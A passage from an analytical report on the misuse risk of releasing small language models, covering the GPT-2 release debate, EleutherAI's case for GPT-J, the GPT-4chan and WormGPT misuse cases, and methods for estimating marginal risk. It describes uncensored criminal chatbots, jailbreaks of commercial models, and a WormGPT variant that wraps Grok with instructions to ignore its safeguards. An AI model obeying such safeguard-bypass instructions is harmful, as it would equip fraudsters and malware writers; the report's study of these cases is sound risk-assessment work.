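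A week later Leahy decided against it. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had left him unconvinced, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy still thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little harm. But he now believed that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that researchers would by then need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. He reasoned that if every delay drew ridicule or a rival release, nobody would take the time to check whether a model was safe.

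The copy also did not work well. In *Addendum* (2019), Leahy reported a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a standard test, against 8.6 for the original. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He acknowledged that withholding it was a gesture, though he thought someone might save computing time by starting from his weights. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, the group that released the larger GPT-J in 2021.

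Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded where Leahy had not. In August, just after OpenAI released the 774-million-weight version, they published a model with 1.5 billion weights that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy only made sense if copying GPT-2 was difficult and took specialised knowledge. Neither student had worked on language models before, so they reasoned that a very large number of other people could also copy it, and that publishing their version would at least help people working on detection.

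Copying GPT-2 was somewhat harder than this suggests. The students adapted code that the Grover team had published and kept most of its settings. Google provided the computing, which they estimated at about $50,000. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but produced a much weaker model. From late August, however, anyone could download the Brown project's model, which was close to the one OpenAI was withholding.

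The students also had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Gokaslan and Cohen gathered links in the same way, extracted the English text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They published the result as OpenWebText, which became far more widely used than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that it was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month. Several of the small models whose impact statements appear above were trained on it. Gokaslan also co-wrote the MDLM paper, which called its training data "trivial" in its checklist answer.

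In November, OpenAI acknowledged that motivated groups could replicate language models even if the developers did not release them. GPT-2 had not changed since February, but by November a developer could also defend releasing its full weights by pointing to an equivalent that was already public.

### The dispute over the delay

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. *OpenAI*, an open letter in The Gradient asking the laboratory to publish the model, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had not ruined society because everyone knows that pictures can be fake. On this view, wide access protects people because they learn to distrust the kinds of fakes they see often.

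The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media to find out what was true. Each picture faked in Photoshop takes skill and time, while a language model can write thousands of articles unattended. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had warned that such models could fill the web with plausible prose and drown out everyone else. He still set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), because he thought it had received too little careful attention, but he did not claim to know which side was right.

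In August, Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow down work on countermeasures than to prevent copying. The evidence for this is mixed. Grover's results support it, but researchers can train a detector on samples of text without having the weights, and in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each version and setting, including the unreleased versions. Researchers still needed the weights to study fine-tuned versions, which were the hardest to detect. Only OpenAI's partners had the weights.

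Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because GPT-2 was easy to replicate, but she thought it might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran AI2, praised the intention but questioned the fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the episode as practice. He argued that if researchers ever built something really dangerous, they would need past examples of how to handle it, and somebody had to create them.

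The better defence is that waiting let OpenAI see test results before deciding whether to publish weights it could never take back. In February, nobody had tested how convincing GPT-2 was or how well detectors worked on it. This defence justifies a delay only while the delay can still affect what people can get. That remained true for about six months, while several groups built similar models but none published one at full size. Once the Brown students did, alarming results from Cornell or Middlebury would have come too late to stop people from getting such a model.

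### What the case implies now

Developers now release models of this size every day. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the baseline in the rewritten impact statement above, has about as many weights as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI held back for nine months. Training has also become cheap. In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how to train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The full version costs more to train because it has about twelve times as many weights. But better models are free, so nobody needs to train it, and withholding a model as weak as GPT-2 today would protect nobody.

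The wave of machine-written fakes that OpenAI feared did not follow GPT-2's release. The delay can't explain this, because the full model has been public since November 2019. Perhaps the text was too unreliable to save a propagandist much work. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed because the text was hard to detect. People did later use language models for spam and propaganda, but they had much better models by then. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of misuse but misjudged which model would make it worthwhile.

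Clark came to a similar view. In an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared the decision to a trade in which the investor is right about what will happen but wrong about when. He warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, though he still wanted governments to monitor AI more systematically, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019.

Researchers could reasonably cite GPT-2's record when they release a small model, but models with the same number of weights can differ in capability. Qwen2.5-1.5B writes far better than GPT-2 because its developers trained it on much more text, so GPT-2's largely harmless history is weak evidence about a modern model of the same size. It is better evidence about the 170-million-weight models of Deschenaux and Gulcehre, which are close in size to the version OpenAI published in February 2019.

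## GPT-J: the case for its release and how it was later misused

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time it never published the weights, and customers could use the model only through OpenAI's own service. That July, a group of volunteers called EleutherAI set out to build a version that anyone could download. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, had withheld his own copy of GPT-2 the year before.

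EleutherAI's early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, who worked together on a public chat server (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*). They released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, then GPT-J with 6 billion in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B with 20 billion in 2022. Each was the largest English model of its type that the public could download at the time, apart from Megatron, an 11-billion-weight model that did worse than much smaller ones. GPT-J has fewer than half as many weights as MiniCPM5, so it is small by 2026 standards.

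### EleutherAI's reasons

In a 2021 post called *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI defended its plan to replicate GPT-3 at roughly full size. The group never built a model that large, but its reasoning also applies to GPT-J.

EleutherAI's boldest claim is that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper about it. The paper showed that OpenAI had simply made a known design much bigger. From then on, any organisation with enough money could build its own large model, and EleutherAI named six from other developers as examples. It also cited an OpenAI estimate that the first developer of such a model leads by about six months at best.

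EleutherAI gave no calculation for the 99 percent figure, and its plausibility depends on what counts as damage, which the post doesn't define. The paper may well have done most of the damage if that means drawing other laboratories into a race to build larger models. But it did almost nothing to enable scam emails, because a scammer would need the model itself to generate them, not just a description of it.

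EleutherAI's second claim partly fills this gap. It expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to cause more than 99 percent of the harm. Because it was thinking of well-funded organisations, it thought that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile. A year later, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote more directly in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that the companies and governments that can afford to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than "a random individual".

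The argument depends heavily on that 99 percent, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that people misusing language models do 100 units of harm in total, that funded organisations with their own models do 99 of them, and that releasing a model triples the harm everyone else does. Then suppose instead that the funded organisations do only 70:

```
99 + 3·1   =  102    (harm rises by 2%)
70 + 3·30  =  160    (harm rises by 60%)
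```

In both cases the release makes no difference to the funded organisations. These organisations plausibly cause most of the harm from state propaganda and sabotage. That is harder to believe for fraud and harassment, which many people with little money also commit, and the post gives no evidence of how much of the harm each group causes.

EleutherAI also argued that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous", because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. This is a fair argument about takeover, since a smaller model of the same design was unlikely to do what GPT-3 had not. But it is weak evidence about misuse, because a model far too weak to end the world can still be useful for fraud. OpenAI also ran GPT-3 on its own computers and could cut off a customer's access, which nobody could do to a person with a copy of GPT-J.

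The group first argued that some safety research requires the weights. Researchers need them to study how a model works inside, and a tiny model would not do because some abilities appear only in larger ones. This argument is about benefits, so it could justify a release even if the release added some risk. It also has decent evidence behind it. Black and colleagues listed published studies that earlier public models had made possible, including work on how models memorise and leak their training data.

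Finally, EleutherAI argued that delaying releases does not protect the public from false information. It compared language models to Photoshop, as The Gradient's open letter about GPT-2 had done, and described keeping models behind a paid service as "security theatre". Troll farms were already cheap and easy to run, and recommendation algorithms were already spreading disinformation. For propaganda, the harm people do without a language model is a better baseline than GPT-3. If hired writers are cheap enough, a free model saves a propagandist little. But this argument holds only if the model is no cheaper or better than the writers, and EleutherAI did not compare their prices in the post.

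The group said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3. The group was therefore not arguing for releasing everything. Its confidence came from the existence of a model of similar size with a known record. But the group did not say in its post how far beyond existing models a new one would have to go to count as unprecedented, which leaves a wide range undecided. Black and colleagues were more careful about this when they released the 20-billion-weight model. They wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and that other developers should think about their own case.

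### Twelve larger models and none to download

Other organisations built models like GPT-3, as EleutherAI had expected. When Black and colleagues described GPT-NeoX-20B in April 2022, twelve language models of its type were larger. GPT-3 was the only one of the twelve the public could use, and only by paying OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies that made them could download any of the twelve.

Twelve stronger models therefore existed, but a stronger model was available only to people willing to use a service that OpenAI controlled. Black and colleagues knew of only a few models larger than GPT-2 that people could download and alter: EleutherAI's own; a Chinese one called PanGu-α; the Megatron model, whose published code did not work; and a family from Meta called FairSeq, which had appeared a few months earlier.

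They also ran GPT-J and several sizes of GPT-3 through the same tests. OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the GPT-3 versions it sold, so the sizes here are outside estimates. Scores are the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7 billion) | GPT-3 Davinci (about 175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
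| Picking the sensible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 40.9 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 23.8 | 2.5 | 76.9 |

GPT-J was about as good as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size and much better at arithmetic, but clearly worse than the largest version. It added nothing beyond what the best existing model could do. However, it had more than twice as many weights as GPT-Neo, the best English model that people could already download, and it gave anyone with suitable hardware a model about as good as one OpenAI was selling. The comparison with GPT-Neo is the relevant one for a person who wants to do something OpenAI would forbid.

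EleutherAI answered that such people could build a model themselves. It argued in its post that if "random volunteers on the internet" could do it with donated computing, just about anyone could. But the donation was large. Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 data-centre chips for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, and the result was still only about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Governments and large companies can afford that, but the two best-known misuses of GPT-J came from people who started from weights somebody else had already trained.

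### GPT-4chan

The first was the work of Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos. He fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from a board known for racist and extremist content on the anonymous forum 4chan. Researchers had already published the posts as a dataset, so he did not have to collect them himself. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's style, including its insults and conspiracy theories.

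Kilcher then let the model post on the board automatically, without human review, and did not tell the other users. Most of them did not realise they were arguing with software. In June 2022 he published a video about the project and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the public discussion, which he rarely did. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what Kilcher had done.

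Even people who had not downloaded the weights by then could have rebuilt the model, because Kilcher had published his code and both GPT-J and the dataset were still public.

GPT-3 was stronger than GPT-J but of little use for a project like Kilcher's, because OpenAI could have ended such a project at any point. EleutherAI had no way of knowing that the project existed. GPT-J was also not the strongest model Kilcher could have downloaded, since GPT-NeoX-20B was already out. But Black and colleagues recommended two high-end graphics cards or one professional one just to run GPT-NeoX-20B, and fine-tuning it took a good deal more hardware. Whatever Kilcher's reasons were, a person with a limited budget would sensibly pick the smaller model, so the strongest available model is not always the one that matters for misuse.

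It is unclear how much harm GPT-4chan did. It posted to a board where people were already writing the same things, so its posts probably added little harm there beyond deceiving readers. The downloadable weights were more worrying because someone could have used them to harass people elsewhere, but there is no good evidence that anyone did.

It is also doubtful how much the release of GPT-J is to blame for this. By June 2022, Meta's FairSeq family included a model with 6.7 billion weights that scored about the same as GPT-J on the first two tests in the table. Without GPT-J, Kilcher could have used that model instead. GPT-J's release a year earlier had mattered most in the months before anything similar was available.

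### WormGPT

The second case was a commercial chatbot called WormGPT. In March 2023 a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer announced on Hack Forums, a large forum for trading hacking tools, that he was developing it. ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 2022, but he offered WormGPT as an alternative that would help with illegal work. It went on sale in June. *Hype vs. Reality*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, reported that a subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year and a private installation cost €5,000.

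WormGPT became widely known in July, when another security company, SlashNext, asked it to write an email that would trick an employee into paying a false invoice. SlashNext called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two readers who commented on the story at journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2023), thought the email had all the usual signs of a scam. SlashNext did not test the email on people who might have fallen for it, so neither opinion shows whether it would have worked.

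The programmer told Krebs that WormGPT had run on GPT-J since its launch. He declined to discuss where the service's models came from, but said its dataset was very large and called this the game changer. He claimed to have about 200 paying customers. He also said anyone who tried WormGPT would find it no different from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a request worded to get a model past its safeguards).

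*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces, with altered wording, a forum post by the makers of a much-reported tool built on GPT-J and sold to criminals. The makers wrote that anyone could get similar results from GPT-J or better ones from ChatGPT, and that the press should have said so. Small-model researchers make the same argument in their impact statements. However, sellers under pressure from journalists have an obvious reason to play down their product. While he was looking for customers, WormGPT's maker had called ChatGPT jailbreaks unreliable and his own system fully customised.

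By August he was adding restrictions to WormGPT. He told Krebs on Security that he had blocked it from generating text about murder, drug trafficking, ransomware and financial crime, and that he was working on blocking false-invoice emails too. These restrictions would have removed the main reason to pay for it. On 8 August, the day Krebs published the interview, he announced that the project was over and blamed the publicity.

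### Whether buyers wanted a weaker model

The WormGPT episode can be read as refuting the standard argument that releasing a weaker model adds little misuse risk when a stronger one is public. ChatGPT was stronger, public, cheap and famous, but people who wanted to commit fraud paid €100 a month for a tool built on a weaker model because ChatGPT would refuse them. Propagandists who run models on their own machines may have similar reasons.

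Payments to WormGPT are some evidence of demand. In *Malla*, a study of 212 malicious services and projects built on language models, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325, or about $340 each. This is far fewer payments than 200 customers would have made, although some may have paid earlier or in another way.

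The payments are evidence of demand for WormGPT, but some buyers never received it. Lin and colleagues paid for access for their research and got nothing, and other buyers reported the same problem on underground forums. Payments also continued for about five weeks after the maker announced the end of the project. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from defrauding buyers rather than from selling them a working tool.

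The programmer chose GPT-J, but his advertisements promised customers "multiple AI models" and a custom system. Most customers probably bought it for the promise of no restrictions, without knowing what they would get. The case is therefore good evidence that a seller may build on a weak open model, but poor evidence that users prefer one.

Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on Hack Forums, and that rivals such as FraudGPT and DarkBARD most likely passed their customers' requests to ChatGPT or Google's chatbot. Lin and colleagues could confirm the underlying model for four of the services they bought or received as samples, and all four used OpenAI models. Another service, FreedomGPT, appeared to use a version of Meta's Llama 2 altered to remove its refusals. In 2023, then, most sellers found it easier to get around the safeguards of a strong closed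 model than to run a weak open one.

The opposite view is that these tools were mostly hype. Sancho and Ciancaglini, of Trend Micro, found no solid proof that several of them worked. They concluded that criminals had little need for their own model because ChatGPT already did what they wanted. This conclusion is easier to believe because Trend Micro sells protection against cybercrime and would gain from a more frightening one.

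The most thorough evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who picked out 97,895 AI-related discussions from a collection of more than 100 million cybercrime forum posts. Of those discussions, which date from November 2022 to December 2025, they read more than 3,000 closely. WormGPT and similar tools attracted a lot of interest, but most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. People complained that the tools could not produce working code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence of anyone describing success with the tools, either for learning to hack or for writing software. A further sample, up to July 2026, did not change the overall findings.

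This is good evidence about hacking but weaker evidence about scam emails, because a fraudster whose emails work has no reason to tell a forum. Beginners who try to write malicious software quickly find out that it doesn't run, and they complain. Hughes and colleagues note that they could not see private groups or more professional criminals, and they did find that AI made a difference in mass-produced approach emails, romance scams and networks of fake accounts. But the people they observed mostly used ordinary commercial products for this, and no tool built on GPT-J stands out.

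Nobody seems to have measured what WormGPT could do. Lin and colleagues tested the malicious code and scam emails that nine other services produced, and some did well. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote code that ran and that antivirus programs missed, and WolfGPT wrote readable emails that got past a spam filter. WolfGPT ran on an OpenAI model, and the other two showed signs of doing so. These results are some evidence of the harm people could do with closed models in 2023, but they aren't evidence about GPT-J.

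The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about why somebody would use a weaker model and the second is about how much damage followed. A weak model without safeguards attracted a seller and some buyers, which refutes the claim that nobody would bother with one and counts against assuming that everyone with bad intentions will use the strongest model. The damage was still probably small, because the tool wasn't very good, so WormGPT doesn't prove that small models are dangerous.

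Safeguards on closed models have also improved since then, which makes the first reading more relevant. Hughes and colleagues report that from late 2024 forum users found it increasingly hard to find jailbreaks for the main commercial chatbots, and that the ones they found usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open models on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody else can update the model, but they found these models slower and much less useful. The researchers, who are otherwise sceptical of the AI companies, concluded that safeguards do hold back large-scale misuse by beginners. Better safeguards on the strongest models make weaker models without safeguards more attractive, so companies that judge their own models by what rivals have released must also consider whether people would switch.

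As with GPT-4chan, GPT-J's release mattered less than it appears. By the time WormGPT went on sale, GPT-NeoX-20B had been downloadable for more than a year and did better than GPT-J on nearly all of Black and colleagues' tests. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model were also circulating. If EleutherAI had never released GPT-J, the programmer could have built WormGPT on another open model within days. But one of the most likely substitutes was GPT-NeoX-20B, which was EleutherAI's own next release. A developer who justifies a release by pointing to alternatives should be able to name some that other people made.

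### Later tools sold as WormGPT

The name outlived the product. Other sellers took it over, and the models behind it changed:

| On sale from | Underlying model | Who could get that model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-J | anyone, as a download |
| October 2024 | Mixtral | anyone, as a download |
| February 2025 | Grok | customers of xAI |
| September 2025 | the sellers will not say | unknown |

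Simonovich (2025), of the security company Cato Networks, identified the models behind the two middle versions in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*. He got access to both tools and found that they would write scam emails and password-stealing programs on request. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the seller may have fine-tuned the model. The other passed requests to Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, along with instructions to ignore its safeguards. Neither Mistral AI nor xAI had answered a request for comment when CyberScoop published *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

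The sellers of both tools were using models far stronger than GPT-J, which had dropped out of the trade once better models were easy to get. A new model of 170 million weights would be of no use to these sellers. This supports the argument for releasing small research models, at least for this kind of misuse. The Grok version also shows that a closed model can be misused in the same way if its maker's safeguards fail, although xAI could in principle find the seller's account and close it.

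These tools seem to have made little difference to the most capable attackers. CyberScoop noted in June 2025 that American intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google had all said that language models had not yet fundamentally changed the work of hacking groups linked to Russia, China or Iran. Those statements were about language models in general, many of which are much better than anything sold under the WormGPT name.

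The fourth version, advertised on the messaging service Telegram as WormGPT 4, costs $50 a month or $220 for permanent access, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. Unit 42 got the tool to write a working program that locks a victim's files, and warns that such tools give beginners abilities that used to require expertise. The tests show that the tool can produce something harmful, but they don't measure marginal risk because they don't compare it with what a beginner could get elsewhere.

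Prices give a rough hint about that comparison. Hughes and colleagues suggest that, for services that make fake nude images, prices over time could show how well safeguards are working, since people pay more for what is hard to get. WormGPT cost €100 a month in 2023, and its namesake costs about half that. Unit 42 also describes a free competitor, KawaiiGPT, whose developer claims more than 500 registered users. Low prices could mean that the tools are bad or that few people want them. They could also mean that chatbots that will write scam emails are no longer scarce, in which case one more small model without safeguards adds very little risk.

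## Two methods for estimating added misuse risk

The GPT-J cases do not show how much harm the model's release added, because nobody compared what people did with the model to what they would have done without it. Researchers have proposed two ways to make this comparison. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for gathering the evidence. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates when a language model saves a propagandist money and which model the propagandist would choose.

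### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their procedure from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time. For scam emails, the steps would go like this:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that person is and what resources they have. A lone scammer and a government agency would send different emails in different numbers.
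2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent scam emails long before language models existed, so the assessor finds out how much harm these already do.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, warnings built into operating systems and laws against fraud, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter stops a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it, a model that writes such emails adds little.
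5. Judge how easily people could defend against whatever risk is new. Models can help here, as Grover did by detecting its own articles.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether filters will keep up as models improve.

In the fourth step, the assessor does the subtraction that defines marginal risk, which requires information from the first three steps. In impact statements for small-model papers, researchers mostly skip to the fourth step. When they write that "stronger models are publicly available," they are making a claim about marginal risk without having said who would misuse the model or what stops that person today.

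Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that companies also neglect the first step, routinely leaving their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent when they test models before release. Zhang proposes that they write down six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The scheme was designed for hacking and weapons of mass destruction, but WormGPT shows why it would help elsewhere. Many WormGPT customers probably could not have run GPT-J themselves, but its maker could set up the model and sell them access, so an assessor who considered only the customers would have missed the threat.

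### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on published research. They picked one study for each of seven kinds of misuse that people associate with open-weight models, and checked whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Only one study covered all six. The fourth step had the worst results:

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Example of a gap |
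|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | none | whether open models help emails get past existing filters |
| Malicious software | none | comparison with closed models or information online |
| Disinformation | none | whether the text influences anyone |
| Biological weapons | none | comparison with information online |
| Voice-cloning scams | some | direct comparison with closed models |
| Fake intimate images | some | comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
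| Images of child sexual abuse | full | none |

The complete study, by David Thiel and colleagues, first measured a baseline, finding that less than 1 percent of the material on forums for sharing images of child sexual abuse was photorealistic and computer-generated. The researchers traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, and explained that watermarks had not helped because users could disable them. They also described harms that older tools had not caused on the same scale, such as moderators having to search through lifelike fakes to find real children in danger.

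The four studies with no evidence of marginal risk are mainly about text and code, while the other three are about images and voices. One likely reason is that investigators can count fake images on a forum and often tell which software made them. They can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote a false news story, let alone which model, so the most important evidence about small language models is the hardest to collect after release.

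Seven hand-picked studies cannot show how good the research was in general, and some were not meant to measure marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself demonstrate added risk. Nor does it demonstrate that there is none. Some of the reviewers worked for organisations that publish open models, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, so they may have been readier to notice missing evidence of harm than missing evidence of safety. However, they give reasons for every score, which readers can check.

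### Why two kinds of misuse came out differently

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection (the search for security flaws in software) but considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people made without their consent.

Attackers already had good tools for finding security flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open-weight models. It was also not clear that closed models were safer. ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found the flaw when shown the same faulty code, and a request to find a flaw looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix it. Defenders could use the models too, and they have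 better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Before open-weight image generators, people who wanted to make fake intimate images had Photoshop, which takes time and skill, and later some cruder automatic tools. With an open-weight generator, one person could fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular woman, and others with no expertise could then use it. Makers of closed generators can block such requests, but users of open ones can easily get around the restrictions. Preventing this misuse was difficult because the software was widespread and ran on ordinary laptops and even phones. The most practical measures were to remove the fine-tuned models and the images from websites.

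The low rating for vulnerability detection applies to early 2024. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, as the tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 showed, so an assessor might well rate it differently now.

Small models can cause harm, as the case of intimate images shows. An image generator that runs on a phone did serious damage because its users could not easily get the same result another way, closed models could refuse their requests, and victims had little protection. A small language model would raise a similar concern if the same conditions held for some harmful kind of text. They do not hold for ordinary fake news in English, which people can already write by hand or with better free models.

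Kapoor and colleagues admit that their procedure is not enough to decide on a release. It does not weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose if a developer withholds a model. It cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of. It also cannot make model developers and social media companies work together, even when it shows that they need to. The first two gaps matter less for a small research model than for a powerful one, because even a modest benefit outweighs a risk close to zero, and a model with no new abilities is unlikely to create unforeseen risks. It matters more here that the six steps give no rule for turning the evidence into an amount of added risk, so two assessors could complete them all and still disagree about whether that risk is small.

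### What a propagandist pays

Musser's model does produce amounts, although they are costs rather than harms. It deals with influence operations, which are organised, covert attempts to shift public opinion, and covers only the cost of writing their social media posts. In the main version, a language model drafts posts and a person approves or rejects each one, perhaps after a light edit. The quantities are:

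| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | writer's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | share of drafts that are usable | 0 to 1 |

The wages and writing speeds come from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations, and the reviewing speeds from studies of programmers who used AI assistants. The cost of each usable post is then:

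```
by hand:        w / L
with a model:   (w / (α·L) + IC) / p
```

The second line divides by p because the person has to read the bad drafts too. If one draft in four is usable, each published post requires four reviews.

Running the model is cheap compared with wages, so Musser's rule of thumb is that a model saves money when α is greater than 1/p. For example, if reviewing is six times as fast as writing, about one usable draft in six is enough. To allow for uncertainty, Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. On average, a model began to save money when 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51 percent.

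A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to about 70 percent. If 75 percent of a model's drafts were usable, a propagandist would save about $3 million over ten million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimates from Twitter's published data that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than ten million tweets by the end of 2021.

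A fairly poor model could pass a 25 percent threshold, which counts against the assumption that a weak model is useless to a propagandist. But the threshold compares the model only with writing by hand, and a propagandist can also choose among models.

### A monitored model or an open one

Musser treats the risk of losing an account with a closed model as another cost. Let λ be the chance that any one draft leads to detection, and P the cost of getting back in, which Musser takes to be between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. Leaving aside set-up costs, and if both models cost the same to run, the closed one is cheaper when:

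```
P·λ < (w / (α·L) + IC) · (p_closed − p_open) / p_open
```

The left side is the expected cost of detection per draft. The right side is what the propagandist saves per draft by having fewer bad ones to read. The cheapest choice depends on which models are good enough to beat writing by hand:

- If neither is, the propagandist writes by hand.
- If the open model is good enough and also better than the closed one, the propagandist uses it, and monitoring of the closed model makes no difference.
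- If only the closed model is good enough, the propagandist uses it unless monitoring makes writing by hand cheaper.
- If both are good enough and the closed one is better, the propagandist uses the closed one unless monitoring makes the open one cheaper.

A strong open model therefore reduces the cost that monitoring closed models can impose on a propagandist. Without an open model, ideal monitoring could cost the propagandist between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million over ten million posts, depending on how good the closed model is. If an open model performs 90 percent as well, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, that cost falls below $250,000 because the propagandist can switch to the open model.

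The standard argument for releasing small models follows almost directly from Musser's cost model, in which a propagandist writes by hand, uses a closed model, or uses an open one, whichever costs least. A new model can lower the propagandist's costs only if it becomes the cheapest option. An open model that costs more per usable post than an existing free one would not lower them, even if it were far cheaper than writing by hand.

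Musser also considers set-up costs, which bear on EleutherAI's claim that withholding models is futile because well-funded organisations will build their own. If $600 of fine-tuning gets an open model to 85 percent usable drafts, and a private model that never fails costs $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, the private model would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts. A government that could afford to train a model would therefore usually do better to download one. For propaganda, at least, a release can help rich organisations too, if it is the best open model available.

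The calculation assumes that propagandists know their options and pick the cheapest. Musser doubts that they always do. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by mistake. This suggests that their operators chose a familiar service over a cheaper open model.

Musser's paper was the disinformation study in Kapoor and colleagues' review. They gave it full marks for identifying the threat and stating its assumptions, but none for existing defences or evidence of marginal risk. Their main objection was that writing is probably not the largest expense. An operation also has to maintain fake accounts and keep platforms from detecting them, which Musser acknowledges can cost more than the writing. A language model that only writes posts does not make that work cheaper. If writing were a fifth of the budget, a 70 percent saving on writing would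 reduce the total cost by only 14 percent.

### A small model used for fake news

Suppose a university group publishes a small research model with 300 million weights, trained on English web text. We can apply both methods to the risk that somebody will use it to write fake news.

The six steps start with the threat, which here is one person with a laptop and little money who runs a fake local news site and wants 1,000 articles. Such sites already exist, and people can fill them by hand or with better models. Existing defences, such as platforms removing fake accounts and readers distrusting unknown sites, mostly limit how the articles spread, so they apply whichever model wrote them. New defences should not be especially hard to build, since OpenAI found text from its smallest GPT-2 easier to detect than text from its largest. The main uncertainties are what fine-tuning could add and whether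 the operator works in English. That leaves the fourth step, for which the assessor needs to know whether the small model would give this person anything that a free stronger one would not.

Musser's formula can answer that in money. The free stronger model here is MiniCPM5. Most of the numbers are assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $5.47 | middle of Musser's range |
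| Articles written by hand in an hour | 1 | assumption |
| Speed of reviewing compared with writing | 6 times | middle of Musser's range |
| Running cost per draft, small model | $0.001 | assumption |
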